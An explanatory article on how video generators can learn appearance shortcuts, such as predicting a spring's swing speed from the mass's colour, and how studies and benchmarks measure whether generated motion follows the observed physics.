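# When video generators follow colour instead of motion: learned appearance shortcuts and physical dynamics

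## What does it mean for a video generator to follow a cue instead of the physics?

A video generator is a machine-learning model that produces video frames, often by continuing a few frames that a user supplies. It learns how objects move from its training clips, where an object's appearance is often correlated with its speed. The model may then learn to predict speed from appearance.

In *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a small case of a video generator following colour instead of motion. They trained the generator on synthetic clips of a coloured mass swinging on a spring, in which every red mass swung slowly and every blue mass swung fast. Then they gave it the opening frames of a clip in which a red mass swung fast, a combination absent from the training clips. In many of these tests, the model continued the clip with a red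 mass swinging slowly.

The stiffness of a spring and the mass on its end determine the rate of the swing, and colour has no effect on it. The frames given to the model (its conditioning frames) showed the fast swing, so the correct continuation could be worked out from them. Saying that the generator "follows the colour" describes only its behaviour. Changing the colour in the conditioning frames, while keeping the motion the same, changes the speed of the generated motion.

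### How a latent video generator works

*Video Generation Models as World Models* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a pipeline of a compressor, a large generative network, and a module that feeds in conditions such as text, images or earlier frames.

The compressor is normally a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a video into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns the latent back into pixels. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on an open family of video generators, describes a VAE that shrinks a video by a factor of four in time and eight along each side of the frame. Wang and colleagues used that VAE unchanged on clips of 129 frames, each 128 by 128 pixels. The first frame gets its own slice of the latent and each later group of four frames shares one, which makes 33 slices of 16 by 16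 positions, with 16 numbers at each position. This reduces the 6.3 million pixel values in a clip to about 135,000 numbers.

The next step cuts the grid into small patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the main network handles as one unit. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) introduced this "patchify" step for image generators, along with the diffusion transformer (DiT) network. In the spring model, each token covers roughly 16 by 16 pixels over four frames. A clip has 2,112 tokens, with 1,088 for the conditioning frames and 1,024 for the frames the model must generate.

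A transformer is a stack of blocks with the same layout; the spring model has 30. Each block contains an attention step and a small network that processes every token separately. The attention step computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens, converts the matches into weights, and adds the weighted average of the values to the token. The weighted average is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Tokens exchange information only through attention, so any information about colour or speed in the conditioning frames has to reach the future frames this way.

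What the transformer does with all this is remove noise. In diffusion training, the trainer adds random noise to real data in varying amounts and the network learns to predict the noise. Generation then starts from pure noise and takes it away step by step. Flow matching is a close relative, and both Wan and the spring model use it. It draws a straight line from a noise sample x₀ to a real latent x₁, so that a point on the way is

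x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀, with t running from 0 to 1,

and the network u learns the direction of the line by minimising

L = E ‖u(x_t, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²,

where c stands for the conditions. (The literature calls this direction a "velocity". It is a direction in the space of latents and has nothing to do with how fast an object in the video moves.)

To generate a video, the program fills the future tokens' positions with noise, then repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction, x_{t+Δt} = x_t + Δt·u. Each step needs a full pass through all the blocks (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026, *The Invisible Hand of Physics*). The spring model takes 20 steps, and Wan typically takes around 50. The decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels.

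The loss L measures a distance between two lists of numbers. It has no term for frequency or gravity, and no label that marks some of the numbers as colour and others as motion. The VAE doesn't supply these either, since it is trained to reproduce pictures. Even so, training with this loss can teach a model how things move. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) adapted six generators to clips of a hanging object under earthquake shaking, using the flow-matching loss alone. Wan, which had the lowest trajectory error of the six, was adapted using only rendered lamps, yet it could make the lamp in a real photograph swing in time with the equation of motion. The ordinary loss therefore permits a model that gets the dynamics right but does not require one.

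### Two rules with the same score

A spurious correlation is an association that holds in the training data but breaks in some situation that matters. In the spring clips, colour is spuriously correlated with speed. This makes colour an appearance cue, a visible property that predicts the motion without causing it. A shortcut is a rule that relies on such a cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Its stock example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass. A model trained on data with a spurious correlation may not learn the shortcut.

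A model could predict the motion in the spring clips well using either of two rules. It could estimate the position and rate of swing from the conditioning frames and continue that motion, or it could look up the speed that goes with the colour, red for slow and blue for fast.

Colour alone is not enough to reproduce the training clips, because the red masses swing at a range of slow rates and a mass can be at any point of its swing when the conditioning frames end. To compete with plain continuation, the lookup rule has to use the colour to choose between slow and fast and the frames to settle the details. This mixed rule and plain continuation produce the same video on every training clip. They therefore get the same loss on those clips and the same score on new clips of the same sort, and adding more such clips would not change this.

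They come apart only on combinations that training left out:

| Colour | Motion in the conditioning frames | "Continue the observed motion" | "Look up the colour's speed" | Type of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | slow | slow | slow | aligned |
| blue | fast | fast | fast | aligned |
| red | fast | fast | slow | conflict |
| blue | slow | slow | fast | conflict |

An aligned input pairs colour and motion as in training. A conflict input has the same motion but has the colour that training paired with the other speed. Wang and colleagues also used the same starting noise for both inputs in each pair, so when the aligned input produces fast motion and the conflict input produces slow motion, only the colour can explain the difference.

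This situation is generally called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases where the spurious feature carries extra information. For example, surgeons draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous. Their judgement may rest on things the photograph does not show, so the best possible predictor on that data has to use the ink. In the spring clips, by contrast, a model could ignore colour and predict just as well, at least when the conditioning frames show enough of the swing to fix its rate.

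Underspecification means that the data leave the choice of rule open, so training runs that differ only in their random seed should behave differently on unusual inputs. Wang and colleagues found this in three spring models trained with the same architecture and settings. When they tested the models across a range of colours from red to blue, the share of videos that kept the observed motion differed by about 22 percentage points between the highest and lowest models.

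So far, this shows only that a model can follow the colour. One plausible reason to expect that it will is that colour is easier to detect: any single frame shows it, whereas motion appears only when several frames are compared. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) set up this contrast in a related task, predicting sound from video. A coloured blob travels in one of eight directions over eight frames, the direction determines the sound, and in training the colour matches the direction perfectly. Reassigning the colours reduced a plainly trained model's accuracy at getting the direction right from 1.00 to 0.52. Guessing would give 0.125, so the model had evidently learned some mixture of colour and motion, which is roughly what one should expect in the spring case too.

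### Other ways to get the motion wrong

Video generators make many mistakes about physics, and most of them are not this one.

A generator may fail on a conflict input because it never learned the motion. Aligned inputs test for this. If the generator cannot correctly continue a fast blue mass, we can't attribute its failure on a fast red mass to colour. Wang and colleagues therefore limited their analysis of the model's internals to pairs in which the model continued the aligned input correctly and gave the conflict input the other colour's speed.

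Larger generators provide many possible examples of this more basic failure. In *Motion Without State*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared nine image-to-video models, which animate a still picture, with a physics simulator. In the generated videos, balls on a track barely gained speed from the average slope, and they cleared 43 of 49 barriers higher than their release point. Li and colleagues conclude that the generated motion responds to local visual cues and to constraints on the whole clip, and that the models carry no physical state forward in between. As in the colour shortcut, visible features steer the motion, but a still picture contains no observed motion for the model to override.

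A generator can also fail to respond to a property that affects the correct motion. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026), changing a barrel's mass substantially altered the correct trajectory, but a version of Wan produced almost the same motion for both masses. This is nearly the opposite of the spring case, where the output changes with a property that should make no difference.

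A video generator can also make errors because a test falls outside the range of its training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained generators on balls moving at constant speed, then tested them with speeds and sizes beyond those in training. For a model with 310 million parameters and three million training videos, the average velocity error was 0.012 inside the training range, barely above the 0.010 that their measuring method gives on perfect videos. Outside the range it was 0.427. Making the models or the datasets bigger did not reliably help. A fast red mass is much closer to the training data, which include red masses and that speed but never the two together. Extrapolation to unseen speeds therefore can't explain a failure on this test.

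Finally, there are visual glitches, such as an extra object appearing or a platform changing shape. Human experts who examined clips from five leading generators for *Physion-Eval* (2026) found at least one physical glitch in 83.3% of the videos shot from an outside viewpoint and in 93.5% of the first-person ones. The scenes were all chosen because physics is critical in them, so the figures do not describe generated video in general. Unlike these glitches, the colour shortcut can produce video that looks fine. If a red mass swings slowly and smoothly on a spring, someone who saw only the generated half would see nothing wrong. The error appears only when that half is compared with the frames before it.

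For the same reason, visual quality scores are poor at detecting when a generator follows a cue instead of the physics. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) tested eight models on real-world scenes and found no statistically significant correlation between how realistic their videos looked and how well the videos matched the physics. In the earthquake experiments of *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, another generator, Hunyuan, scored higher than Wan on an appearance metric, although Wan's trajectories were more accurate.

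### Why it matters for world models

A spring moving at the wrong speed is a minor flaw in a film, but such errors matter more when people use a video generator as a world model, which predicts the next state of an environment from its history and, often, an action. He and colleagues list driving, robotics and games among the applications. Wang and colleagues give the example of road footage, in which highways tend to go with fast traffic and residential streets with slow traffic. Given footage of a car racing down a quiet street, a generator that had learned speed from scenery might wrongly predict that the car will slow to the usual pace, just when a planner needs an accurate forecast. This example is still a conjecture, because the measurements in Wang and colleagues' study come from synthetic springs, pendulums and falling masses.

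## What did the first controlled tests of colour against velocity find?

Nearly two years before the spring study, Kang and colleagues trained a video generator on slow red balls and fast blue balls, then gave it the opening frames of a slow blue ball. The generated ball stayed blue but moved much faster than in those frames. This test was a small part of a larger study, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Their main question was whether video generators discover physical laws when given more data and parameters.

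### The simulator and the models

Kang and colleagues made their clips with Box2D, a program that simulates rigid objects in two dimensions. Each clip has 32 frames of 128 by 128 pixels and covers 3.2 seconds in a square world ten units wide. In the simplest clips, one coloured ball crosses the frame at constant speed. Other clips show two balls colliding head-on, or one ball falling in an arc. The scenes have no textures, and the opening frames of each clip allow only one correct continuation.

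The generators were diffusion transformers in four sizes, from 22.5 million to 456 million parameters. They started from random weights, so no earlier training could affect the results. Only the VAE was pretrained, and its weights stayed fixed. Each model received three conditioning frames and generated the other 29.

To score a clip, a program locates each ball by averaging the positions of the pixels in its colour, then works out the velocity from the change in position between frames. The error is

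e = (1 / (N·|T|)) · Σᵢ Σₜ |vᵢ(t) − v̂ᵢ(t)|,

where N is the number of balls, T is the set of frames that show every ball completely, vᵢ(t) is the velocity measured in the generated clip and v̂ᵢ(t) is the true velocity from the simulator. Passing perfect clips through the VAE and back raises the measured error only from 0.0099 to 0.0105, so the compressor preserves nearly all the information about speed.

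The balls in the training clips moved at speeds from 1 to 4. Within that range, bigger models and more data steadily reduced the error for a ball at constant speed. The error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model trained on 30,000 clips to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter model trained on three million. These models can therefore pick up a ball's speed from three frames and continue it.

Scaling was much less useful outside the training range. The 89.5-million-parameter model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to three million clips. Pretraining did not help either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, an open generator already trained on internet video, and got an error of 0.051 inside the range and 0.908 outside it. In the collision task, they also gave a model the starting state as numbers or as a written description.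 Neither reduced the error outside the range, and the written description made it considerably worse.

### Two attributes at a time

The colour test is one of six experiments in which Kang and colleagues compared colour, shape, size and velocity in pairs. Each experiment uses two separate sets of values for both attributes, giving four combinations. As in the spring study, the model trains on two of these combinations and must then continue clips of the other two.

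A correct continuation keeps both attributes as they are in the conditioning frames. If the model changes one to match a pairing from its training data, the experimenters call the attribute it kept "prioritised".

| Pair | Training clips | Result on the swapped combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | red balls, blue squares | kept the colour and changed the shape |
| Size and shape | small objects of one shape, large objects of the other | kept the size and changed the shape |
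| Velocity and shape | slow balls, fast squares | kept the velocity and changed the shape |
| Colour and size | small red balls, large blue balls | kept the colour, with slight shifts in size |
| Size and velocity | two of the four pairings | mostly kept both, with a slight preference for size at extreme values |
| Colour and velocity | slow red balls, fast blue balls | kept the colour, with large shifts in velocity |

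In the colour and shape experiment, a blue ball turned into a blue square immediately after the conditioning frames, and a red square turned into a red ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests.

Kang and colleagues do not say how many tests of colour against velocity they ran or give an average for the shift in speed. They report that no ball changed colour, and a scatter plot shows generated speeds far from those in the conditioning frames. The appendix adds two checks. The first replaced their VAE with the one from CogVideo, another open generator, and trained a new diffusion model with it. Fast red balls then came out much slower than in their conditioning frames, so the effect works in both directions and does not depend on one particular VAE. The second repeated the experiment with only red balls, which removed any conflict between colour and speed. The predictions stayed accurate even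 at extreme speeds, so the shift in motion comes from the conflict with colour rather than from any difficulty with those speeds.

Kang and colleagues derive a ranking from the six experiments: colour > size > velocity > shape. Velocity outranks shape, so appearance does not always override motion in these models. When a model trained only on slow balls and fast squares was given a fast ball, it kept the speed and turned the ball into a square. With the CogVideo VAE, velocity overrode shape in all 1,400 tests.

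### Generalising from the closest example

Kang and colleagues explain these results as "case-based" generalisation, in which a model handles an unfamiliar input by imitating the most similar training clip instead of applying a general rule. The ranking describes how much each attribute counts towards similarity. A slow blue ball shares its colour with the fast blue balls in training and its speed with the slow red ones. If colour counts for more, the fast blue clips are the closest match and the generated ball speeds up.

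One test trained a model only on balls with speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0. When the conditioning frames showed a speed in between, the generated ball's speed tended to drift towards one of the two trained ranges. Colour did not conflict with motion in this test, so a generator can replace the observed speed with a familiar one even when no appearance cue prompts it.

When the gap was narrower, however, the models mostly got the missing speeds right. A model that only copied its nearest example could not do this, because no training clip had the required speed. Restoring part of the missing range also helped, even with the total number of clips held constant. Similarly, in the collision experiments, Kang and colleagues removed square blocks of starting velocities from the training set, and the models still predicted the missing collisions well as long as training data surrounded the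 gap. Errors became large when the test velocities lay beyond the outer edge of the data. The models can evidently interpolate, so "case-based" describes their behaviour far from the training data better than their behaviour overall.

The other experiment compared two models, one trained with mirrored clips and one without. Both trained on balls moving at speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 and were tested on speeds from 1.0 to 2.5. The model trained only on left-to-right motion always kept the balls moving in that direction, though they tended to go too fast. The model that also trained on horizontally flipped clips sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction just after the conditioning frames. Kang and colleagues suggest that this model may have treated the flipped clips as the closest match.

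Case matching explains the reversal only if similarity is measured by something other than velocity, because a ball moving right at 1.0 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. The experiment does not identify that other measure. Perhaps a model trained on both directions occasionally gets the direction wrong for a slow ball, which moves less than three pixels during the three conditioning frames. Either way, the flipped clips introduced an error that the model trained without them did not make. Those clips are all physically correct, so training on valid motion does not guarantee that a model will learn the right rule.

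### When new combinations work

A fast red ball is a new combination of familiar parts, and some new combinations cause these models little trouble. Kang and colleagues tested such combinations on a larger scale with PHYRE, a two-dimensional simulator in which objects fall and collide. Each scene had a red ball and four other objects chosen from eight types, which gives 70 possible combinations, or templates. They trained models on up to 60 templates and kept ten for testing. Ten people watched generated clips and judged, on first impression, whether the clips obeyed the laws of physics.

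| Model | Training templates | Implausible clips, familiar templates | Implausible clips, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million parameters | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million parameters | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million parameters | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million parameters | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations in the training data, not merely the amount of data. The improvement is large, but the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of amount. Each template came with 100,000 clips, so the model with 60 templates also had ten times as many different clips as the model with six. In addition, the judges rated plausibility, which is a looser standard than accuracy, and some clips looked fine to them but did not match the simulator's output.

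These scenes also used colour differently from the ball experiments. Black objects were fixed in place and the others could move. Everything started at rest, and the model received only the first frame, so it had to use appearance to predict what would fall. A model that learned that black objects stay in place would do well on both the old and the new templates. The drop from 67% to 10% is good evidence that broader training helps a model combine objects, but it can't show whether broader training makes a model ignore a misleading colour, because colour was never misleading in these scenes.

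In a smaller appendix experiment that comes closer to the problem, Kang and colleagues trained a model on clips of balls colliding and clips of balls bouncing off a wall. When the bouncing clips included a red ball, the model could combine the two events into a collision followed by a bounce. When they didn't, the red ball sometimes disappeared after the collision. They attribute this to the model retrieving training clips that had no red ball. This resembles the colour and velocity result, where missing examples of one colour's behaviour also made predictions for that colour worse.

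### How far the ranking can be trusted

The experiments establish that colour can override observed velocity in a generator that reads velocity well. The full ranking is less secure.

Writing all four attributes in one line, with the same sign between each pair, hides how much the six comparisons differ in strength. The models clearly favoured every other attribute over shape, and colour over velocity. But they usually kept both colour and size, and both size and velocity. Size ranks second because of slight drifts, some of which appear only at extreme values.

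The ranking also depends on the values chosen. Red and blue are very different colours, while the sizes in the plotted tests differ by at most a factor of two and the speeds by at most a factor of four. There is no common scale for comparing a change from red to blue with a change from slow to fast, and Kang and colleagues did not adjust the attributes to make them equally visible. Colour is considerably more visible than velocity, since a ball covers roughly 250 to 1,000 pixels, nearly all of which show its colour in every frame, but moves only about three to ten pixels over the three conditioning frames. With orange and red balls, or with more conditioning frames, velocity might well have ranked above colour. Wang and colleagues later found that the outcome does change with the shade in their spring models, and that with ambiguous colours the observed motion can even determine the colour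 of the generated mass.

Kang and colleagues found one exception to the ranking. When they replaced the squares in the colour and shape experiment with rings, training on blue balls and red rings, colour no longer consistently took priority over shape. A red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring. They suspect that the ranking reflects how many pixels a change would affect, since turning a ring into a ball means filling its centre. Changing one shape was enough to disrupt the order of colour and shape, so the ranking cannot be a fixed property of video generators.

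All six comparisons also show simple objects moving at constant speed against a plain background. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained generator, but they tested it on unfamiliar speeds, not on conflicts between attributes. The CogVideo check used only that system's VAE. Neither test shows what a generator pretrained on real footage would do with a fast red ball. Kang and colleagues suggest that the low ranking of shape may explain why current generators struggle to keep an object's shape constant, but they base this conjecture on coloured discs and squares.

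### Later work

On their project page, Kang and colleagues conclude, "Video generation fails to learn physical laws from video data, even with scaling." Later studies mostly support the finding about unfamiliar speeds and sizes, but they also suggest that the failure depends on the task and the model's design.

Li, Liu and colleagues (*Learning How the World Evolves*, 2026) used the same simulator for five kinds of motion. Their standard diffusion transformer had an average position error of 0.069 inside the training range and 0.369 outside it. This agrees with the original result, although they trained the model for only 10,000 to 20,000 steps, rather than the original study's 100,000, and report a single run.

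They then built a model that reduces each frame to a set of coordinates, uses fixed arithmetic to calculate velocity and acceleration from the differences between three frames, and learns only how the acceleration changes. Its error was 0.044 inside the range and 0.057 outside. After training only on red balls moving from left to right, it also correctly predicted the motion of a blue square moving from right to left. This result does not test the colour shortcut, because every training ball was red and so colour could not predict speed.

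*Programmatic Video Prediction* takes a different route to a similar end.

The method in *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025) beat all of the original diffusion transformers on balls outside the training range after training on only 10 or 100 clips. The transformers had trained on up to three million clips.

Failure outside the training range also varies by task. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tested video models that predict the results of actions, such as pushing a cube or pouring water. Image similarity hardly changed when a cube-pushing task moved outside the training conditions, but with unfamiliar amounts of water, the models tended to generate believable pictures with the wrong fill level.

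The evidence on whether large generators follow physical laws is mixed. In their study of balls on tracks, Li and colleagues also compared the generated motion with ten mathematical descriptions. Newtonian motion played at a different speed was not the best fit for any of the nine models. But in the earthquake experiments described earlier, an adapted version of Wan could follow an equation of motion closely, so the blunt conclusion on the project page is too broad if it covers every video generator.

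None of these studies repeats the colour and velocity test, and there seems to be no published replication or direct challenge to the ranking. The closest follow-up is the spring study, but Wang and colleagues compared colour only with motion, so only the original experiments support the positions of size and shape.

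## How can one tell which rule a generated video follows?

The velocity error that Kang and colleagues used measures the size of a mistake, but not its cause. The cause is easier to identify in the spring experiment because the two training speeds are far apart. If a fast red mass continues at the speed paired with red in training, the error falls within a specific range that can be predicted from the colour.

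### The clips and the model

Wang and colleagues trained each spring model on 2,048 clips. Half show a red mass swinging at an angular frequency ω between 2.2 and 3.0 radians per second, and half show a blue mass swinging at 5.2 to 6.4. No clip has a frequency between 3.0 and 5.2. A full cycle is 2π radians, so a mass at 2.6 takes about 2.4 seconds to swing back and forth, and a mass at 5.8 about 1.1 seconds.

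The clips run at 20 frames per second, with 65 conditioning frames followed by 64 frames for the model to generate. In the Long version, all 65 conditioning frames show the motion. In the Short version, a plain dark background replaces the first 57, so only the last eight show the motion. Both versions have the same number of tokens, and Wang and colleagues trained separate models on each.

Eight frames span only 0.35 seconds from first to last, about a third of a fast cycle or a seventh of a slow one. The Long frames cover roughly three fast cycles or one and a third slow ones.

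Over those eight frames, a fast mass is easy to tell from a slow one if it starts from a turning point, because in 0.35 seconds a typical fast mass travels about 26 pixels and a typical slow one about 7. It is much harder around the middle of the swing, where a fast mass on a small swing and a slow mass on a large one can cross the centre at nearly the same speed. At the extremes of the trained ranges, their positions over eight frames differ by less than one pixel, so the observed motion in some Short clips barely determines the correct answer.

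The model has 488 million parameters. Most of the analyses use it after 50,000 training updates of 32 clips each, or about 780 passes through the same 2,048 clips. That is far fewer clips than the three million in the largest ball experiments.

### From pixels to a category

Wang and colleagues classify the finished video without examining the inside of the model. A tracking program locates the centre of the mass in every generated frame. It does not use the input's colour label, so it can keep following a mass that changes colour.

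The track then has to pass several validity checks. The program must find the mass in at least 90% of the frames, with no more than three missing in a row. The mass may not jump more than 12 pixels from one frame to the next, including from the last conditioning frame to the first generated one. The fastest mass in the training clips moves about 7 pixels per frame, so correct motion is well within this limit. The mass also may not stray more than 7 pixels vertically. Other checks reject tracks in which the mass splits into pieces, has the wrong size or leaves the picture.

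For tracks that pass, the program fits the curve

x(t) = a cos(ωt) + b sin(ωt) + c,

where x is the horizontal displacement, c is the centre of the swing, and a and b together set its size and starting point. It searches 1,601 values of ω between 1.21 and 8.64 for the best fit, and rejects the result if the track typically deviates from the curve by more than about 4 pixels.

Suppose a red mass swings at 5.8 radians per second, 18 pixels to either side of the centre, and has just reached its right-hand turning point when the conditioning frames end. If the model continues this motion correctly, the mass reaches the left-hand turning point 11 frames later and completes almost three cycles by the end of the clip. If the model generates a swing at 2.6 instead, the mass is still slightly right of centre after 11 frames, and it completes only one and a third cycles. The category depends on the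 fitted frequency:

| Fitted frequency (rad/s) | Where it lies | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | the band of the observed motion (5.2 to 6.4) | physics-following |
| 2.6 | the band that training paired with red (2.2 to 3.0) | shortcut-following |
| 4.1 | the gap between the bands | compromise |
| 7.3 | outside the bands and the gap | off-family |

If the conditioning frames had shown a slow red mass, a fitted frequency of 2.6 would count as physics-following. Such an input is aligned, meaning that the two rules agree on it.

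The "physics-following" label is also only a rough guide to accuracy. A mass that swings at 5.3 in the conditioning frames and at 6.3 in the generated ones is 19% too fast but still in the right band. If it continues at 5.1 instead, it is much closer to 5.3 but counts as a compromise. The label also does not depend on colour, so a fast red mass that turns blue and keeps swinging fast still counts as physics-following. Wang and colleagues measure colour separately by averaging the mass's pixels over the generated frames.

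The study adapted the procedure for its other two systems, so the results are not directly comparable. For the pendulum, the program may miss the bob in up to half the frames, and the bob may jump up to 30 pixels. For the falling mass, red goes with weak gravity and blue with strong gravity. A generated video fails if its fitted gravity is off by 0.002 or more in the study's units. Each colour's range of gravity is 0.022 wide, so a falling mass can fail without coming near the other colour's range.

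### The colour sweep

To test how colour affects the outcome, Wang and colleagues took 64 histories, the swings shown in the conditioning frames, half of them slow and half fast. They rendered each history in 11 colours, evenly spaced from the training red through purple to the training blue, and generated a continuation for each version. All versions of a history have the same motion and starting noise, and differ only in colour.

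Each model generates 704 videos, one for each combination of 64 histories and 11 colours. These are not independent tests, because videos that share a history can fail for the same reason. If eight histories happened to end at an awkward point in the swing and failed in every colour, they would add 88 failures to the count but reflect only eight unlucky draws. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the 64 histories as the sample and the 11 colours as repeated measurements of each.

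Treating all 704 videos as independent can make the standard error much too small. If 60% of them followed the observed motion, the standard error would be 1.8 percentage points assuming independence, but 6.1 points if all 11 versions of a history always had the same outcome. Repeated measurements still help when comparing colours, because each history serves as its own control.

Measuring how much the results vary between training runs requires more models rather than more histories. Wang and colleagues ran the same grid on 15 Short models, and all 10,560 videos passed the validity checks.

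### Reading the physics-follow rate

The physics-follow rate is the share of valid videos whose fitted frequency lies in the band of the observed motion. Its meaning depends on the inputs used.

Imagine a model that ignores the observed rate and obeys colour alone. It generates slow motion for the k reddest of the 11 colours and fast motion for the rest. It is then right about a slow history in k of its 11 colours and about a fast history in the other 11 − k. Since the grid has equal numbers of slow and fast histories, its overall rate is

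½ · k/11 + ½ · (11 − k)/11 = ½.

The result is 50% wherever the model switches from slow to fast. A rate near 50% on the full grid is therefore no evidence that a model uses the observed motion. The conflict endpoints, which are fast histories in pure red and slow histories in pure blue, are a much clearer test because a model that follows colour scores zero on them.

Other simple rules also score 50% on the grid:

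| Rule | Full grid | Aligned endpoints | Conflict endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the observed motion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Look up the colour's speed | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Always swing slowly | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Choose slow or fast at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Scoring slow and fast histories separately distinguishes the last two rules, because a model that always generates slow motion continues every slow history correctly and every fast one incorrectly.

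Real models mix these behaviours, and compromises and off-family videos also lower the rate. Three of the Short models scored 51%, 60% and 73% on the full grid. None of the three was a colour-only model, although the lowest score is almost exactly what such a model would get. At the conflict endpoints, at most 26 of each model's 64 videos had the frequency that matched the colour.

### Error on decoupled data

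Another approach is to choose the appearance of each test clip at random, so that it no longer predicts the cause, and measure how much the error grows. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* does this for models that predict sound from video. In one experiment, a flow-matching generator learned to produce the sounds of eight events from training clips in which appearance always matched the event. When appearance was chosen at random, its mean squared error rose from 0.0016 to 0.171, and the share of sounds that matched the event fell from 100% to 13%.

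This measure also needs a baseline. With eight equally common appearances, a random choice restores the trained pairing one time in eight, so a model that follows appearance alone is right 12.5% of the time. With two speeds, the same reasoning gives the 50% baseline for the spring grid. For squared error, the baseline is the extra error of a pure shortcut predictor. It produces the sound of the wrong event, so its extra error equals the average squared difference between the correct sound and the sound of an event drawn at random.

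But guessing would also give an accuracy of 12.5%. To tell a shortcut from a guess, one has to look at which wrong answer the model gives. In a related experiment with tinted handwritten digits, the generated sound matched the digit that training had paired with the colour, not the digit in the picture. In the spring experiment, the shortcut-following category likewise covers errors that match the outcome predicted from the colour.

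A single average over the test set can also hide differences between parts of the data. When only half of the event types had a misleading appearance in training, the plain model failed severely on decoupled data for those types, with an error of 0.0488, but was nearly perfect for the others, with an error of 0.0012.

### Why a wrong continuation can look right

In the worked example, the red mass was at a turning point when the conditioning frames ended. It was momentarily at rest, so a slow swing can start there with no jump in position or speed. A softer spring or a heavier mass would produce the same swing, so one can detect the error only by comparing the swing with the conditioning frames.

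At other points in the swing, the change is easier to see. A mass crossing the centre must either lose speed abruptly or swing much further out than before. The limit on jumps would not necessarily catch this, since it applies to position, not speed.

Speed is difficult to judge in any generated video because the video alone does not establish how large an object is or how much real time passes between frames. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* when they measured how fast balls fall. Taken at face value, the falls from five generators implied average gravity of 0.38 to 2.27 m/s², compared with 9.81 on Earth. Slow-motion playback could explain such low values. Rescaling time by a single factor for each model brought several averages closer to 9.81, but the results still varied widely from scene to scene.

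They then designed a test that avoids units altogether. Two balls start falling at the same moment from heights h₁ and h₂. Since h = ½gt² for each ball, the times they take to land satisfy

t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂.

A ball dropped from four times the height should take twice as long to land, whatever the gravity, the scale of the scene or the frame rate. Many generated videos broke this rule, and slow motion cannot explain why, because it would lengthen both falls by the same factor.

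The spring experiment also compares the generated frames against the conditioning frames of the same video, so the ratio of the two oscillation frequencies does not depend on the size of the mass or the playback speed.

### What plausibility benchmarks can detect

Human raters can compare a generated swing with the observed one only if they see both. They would probably notice a mass slowing to less than half its previous rate if they saw the whole clip and were asked about the speed.

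*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* decided against using vision-language models (AI models that answer questions about images and video) to judge physics because they were not sensitive enough to violations. The study did use one to assess realism, asking it to pick out the generated video when shown a real and a generated clip. For OpenAI's Sora, it was right only 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although Sora had the lowest physics score of the eight models. That score was low partly because Sora's videos contained cuts, which the physics measures penalise.

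*PVBench* (2026) replaces coarse judgements with 46 measurements, including some of motion and conservation laws. Such measurements can detect a ball that speeds up for no reason. But a slow oscillation on a spring obeys the same laws as a fast one, so it could pass any check based only on the generated frames. *PVBench* also tests generation from text or a still image, not from a moving clip.

Physics-IQ, the benchmark introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, comes closer to the spring test because it compares each generated video with what really happened. The researchers filmed 66 physical experiments twice each, from three angles. A model receives up to three seconds of a recording, or only the last frame of that clip if it accepts a single image, and generates the next five seconds. The second take shows how much the outcome varies naturally, which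 defines a score of 100%. The best model in the original study scored 29.5%, and by mid-2026 the highest score was 62.6%, according to *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the benchmark.

The score combines four measures, which would respond very differently to a spring swinging at the wrong rate. Spatial IoU (intersection over union) takes the area where anything moved during each clip, then divides the area shared by the real and generated videos by the total area covered by either. A slow mass and a fast one that swing equally far cover the same strip, so this measure would be almost perfect. Spatiotemporal IoU compares the moving areas frame by frame and would drop sharply. The third measure is based on how often each place shows movement. The fourth is the average squared difference between pixels, which would rise only slightly. The mass covers about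 1% of the picture, so putting it in the wrong place changes only about 2% of the pixels, apart from the spring itself.

Current generators tend to score much better on where motion happens than on when. In one of the audit's comparisons, which used cleaned-up recordings and clearer prompts, xAI's Grok Imagine Video reached 52% of the natural ceiling on Spatial IoU and 14% on Spatiotemporal IoU. A generator that replaced observed speeds with familiar ones could produce such a gap, but so could many other faults. All six models in the audit started from a single image, so they had no observed speed to replace. In the original study, only two of the eight models accepted several frames.

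The reference recordings can also distort the scores. Rädsch and colleagues found movement unrelated to the physics, such as the motion of the tool that releases a falling object, in 59 of the 198 test videos. The ranking of the six models changed considerably after they removed this movement, clarified the prompts and revised the scoring.

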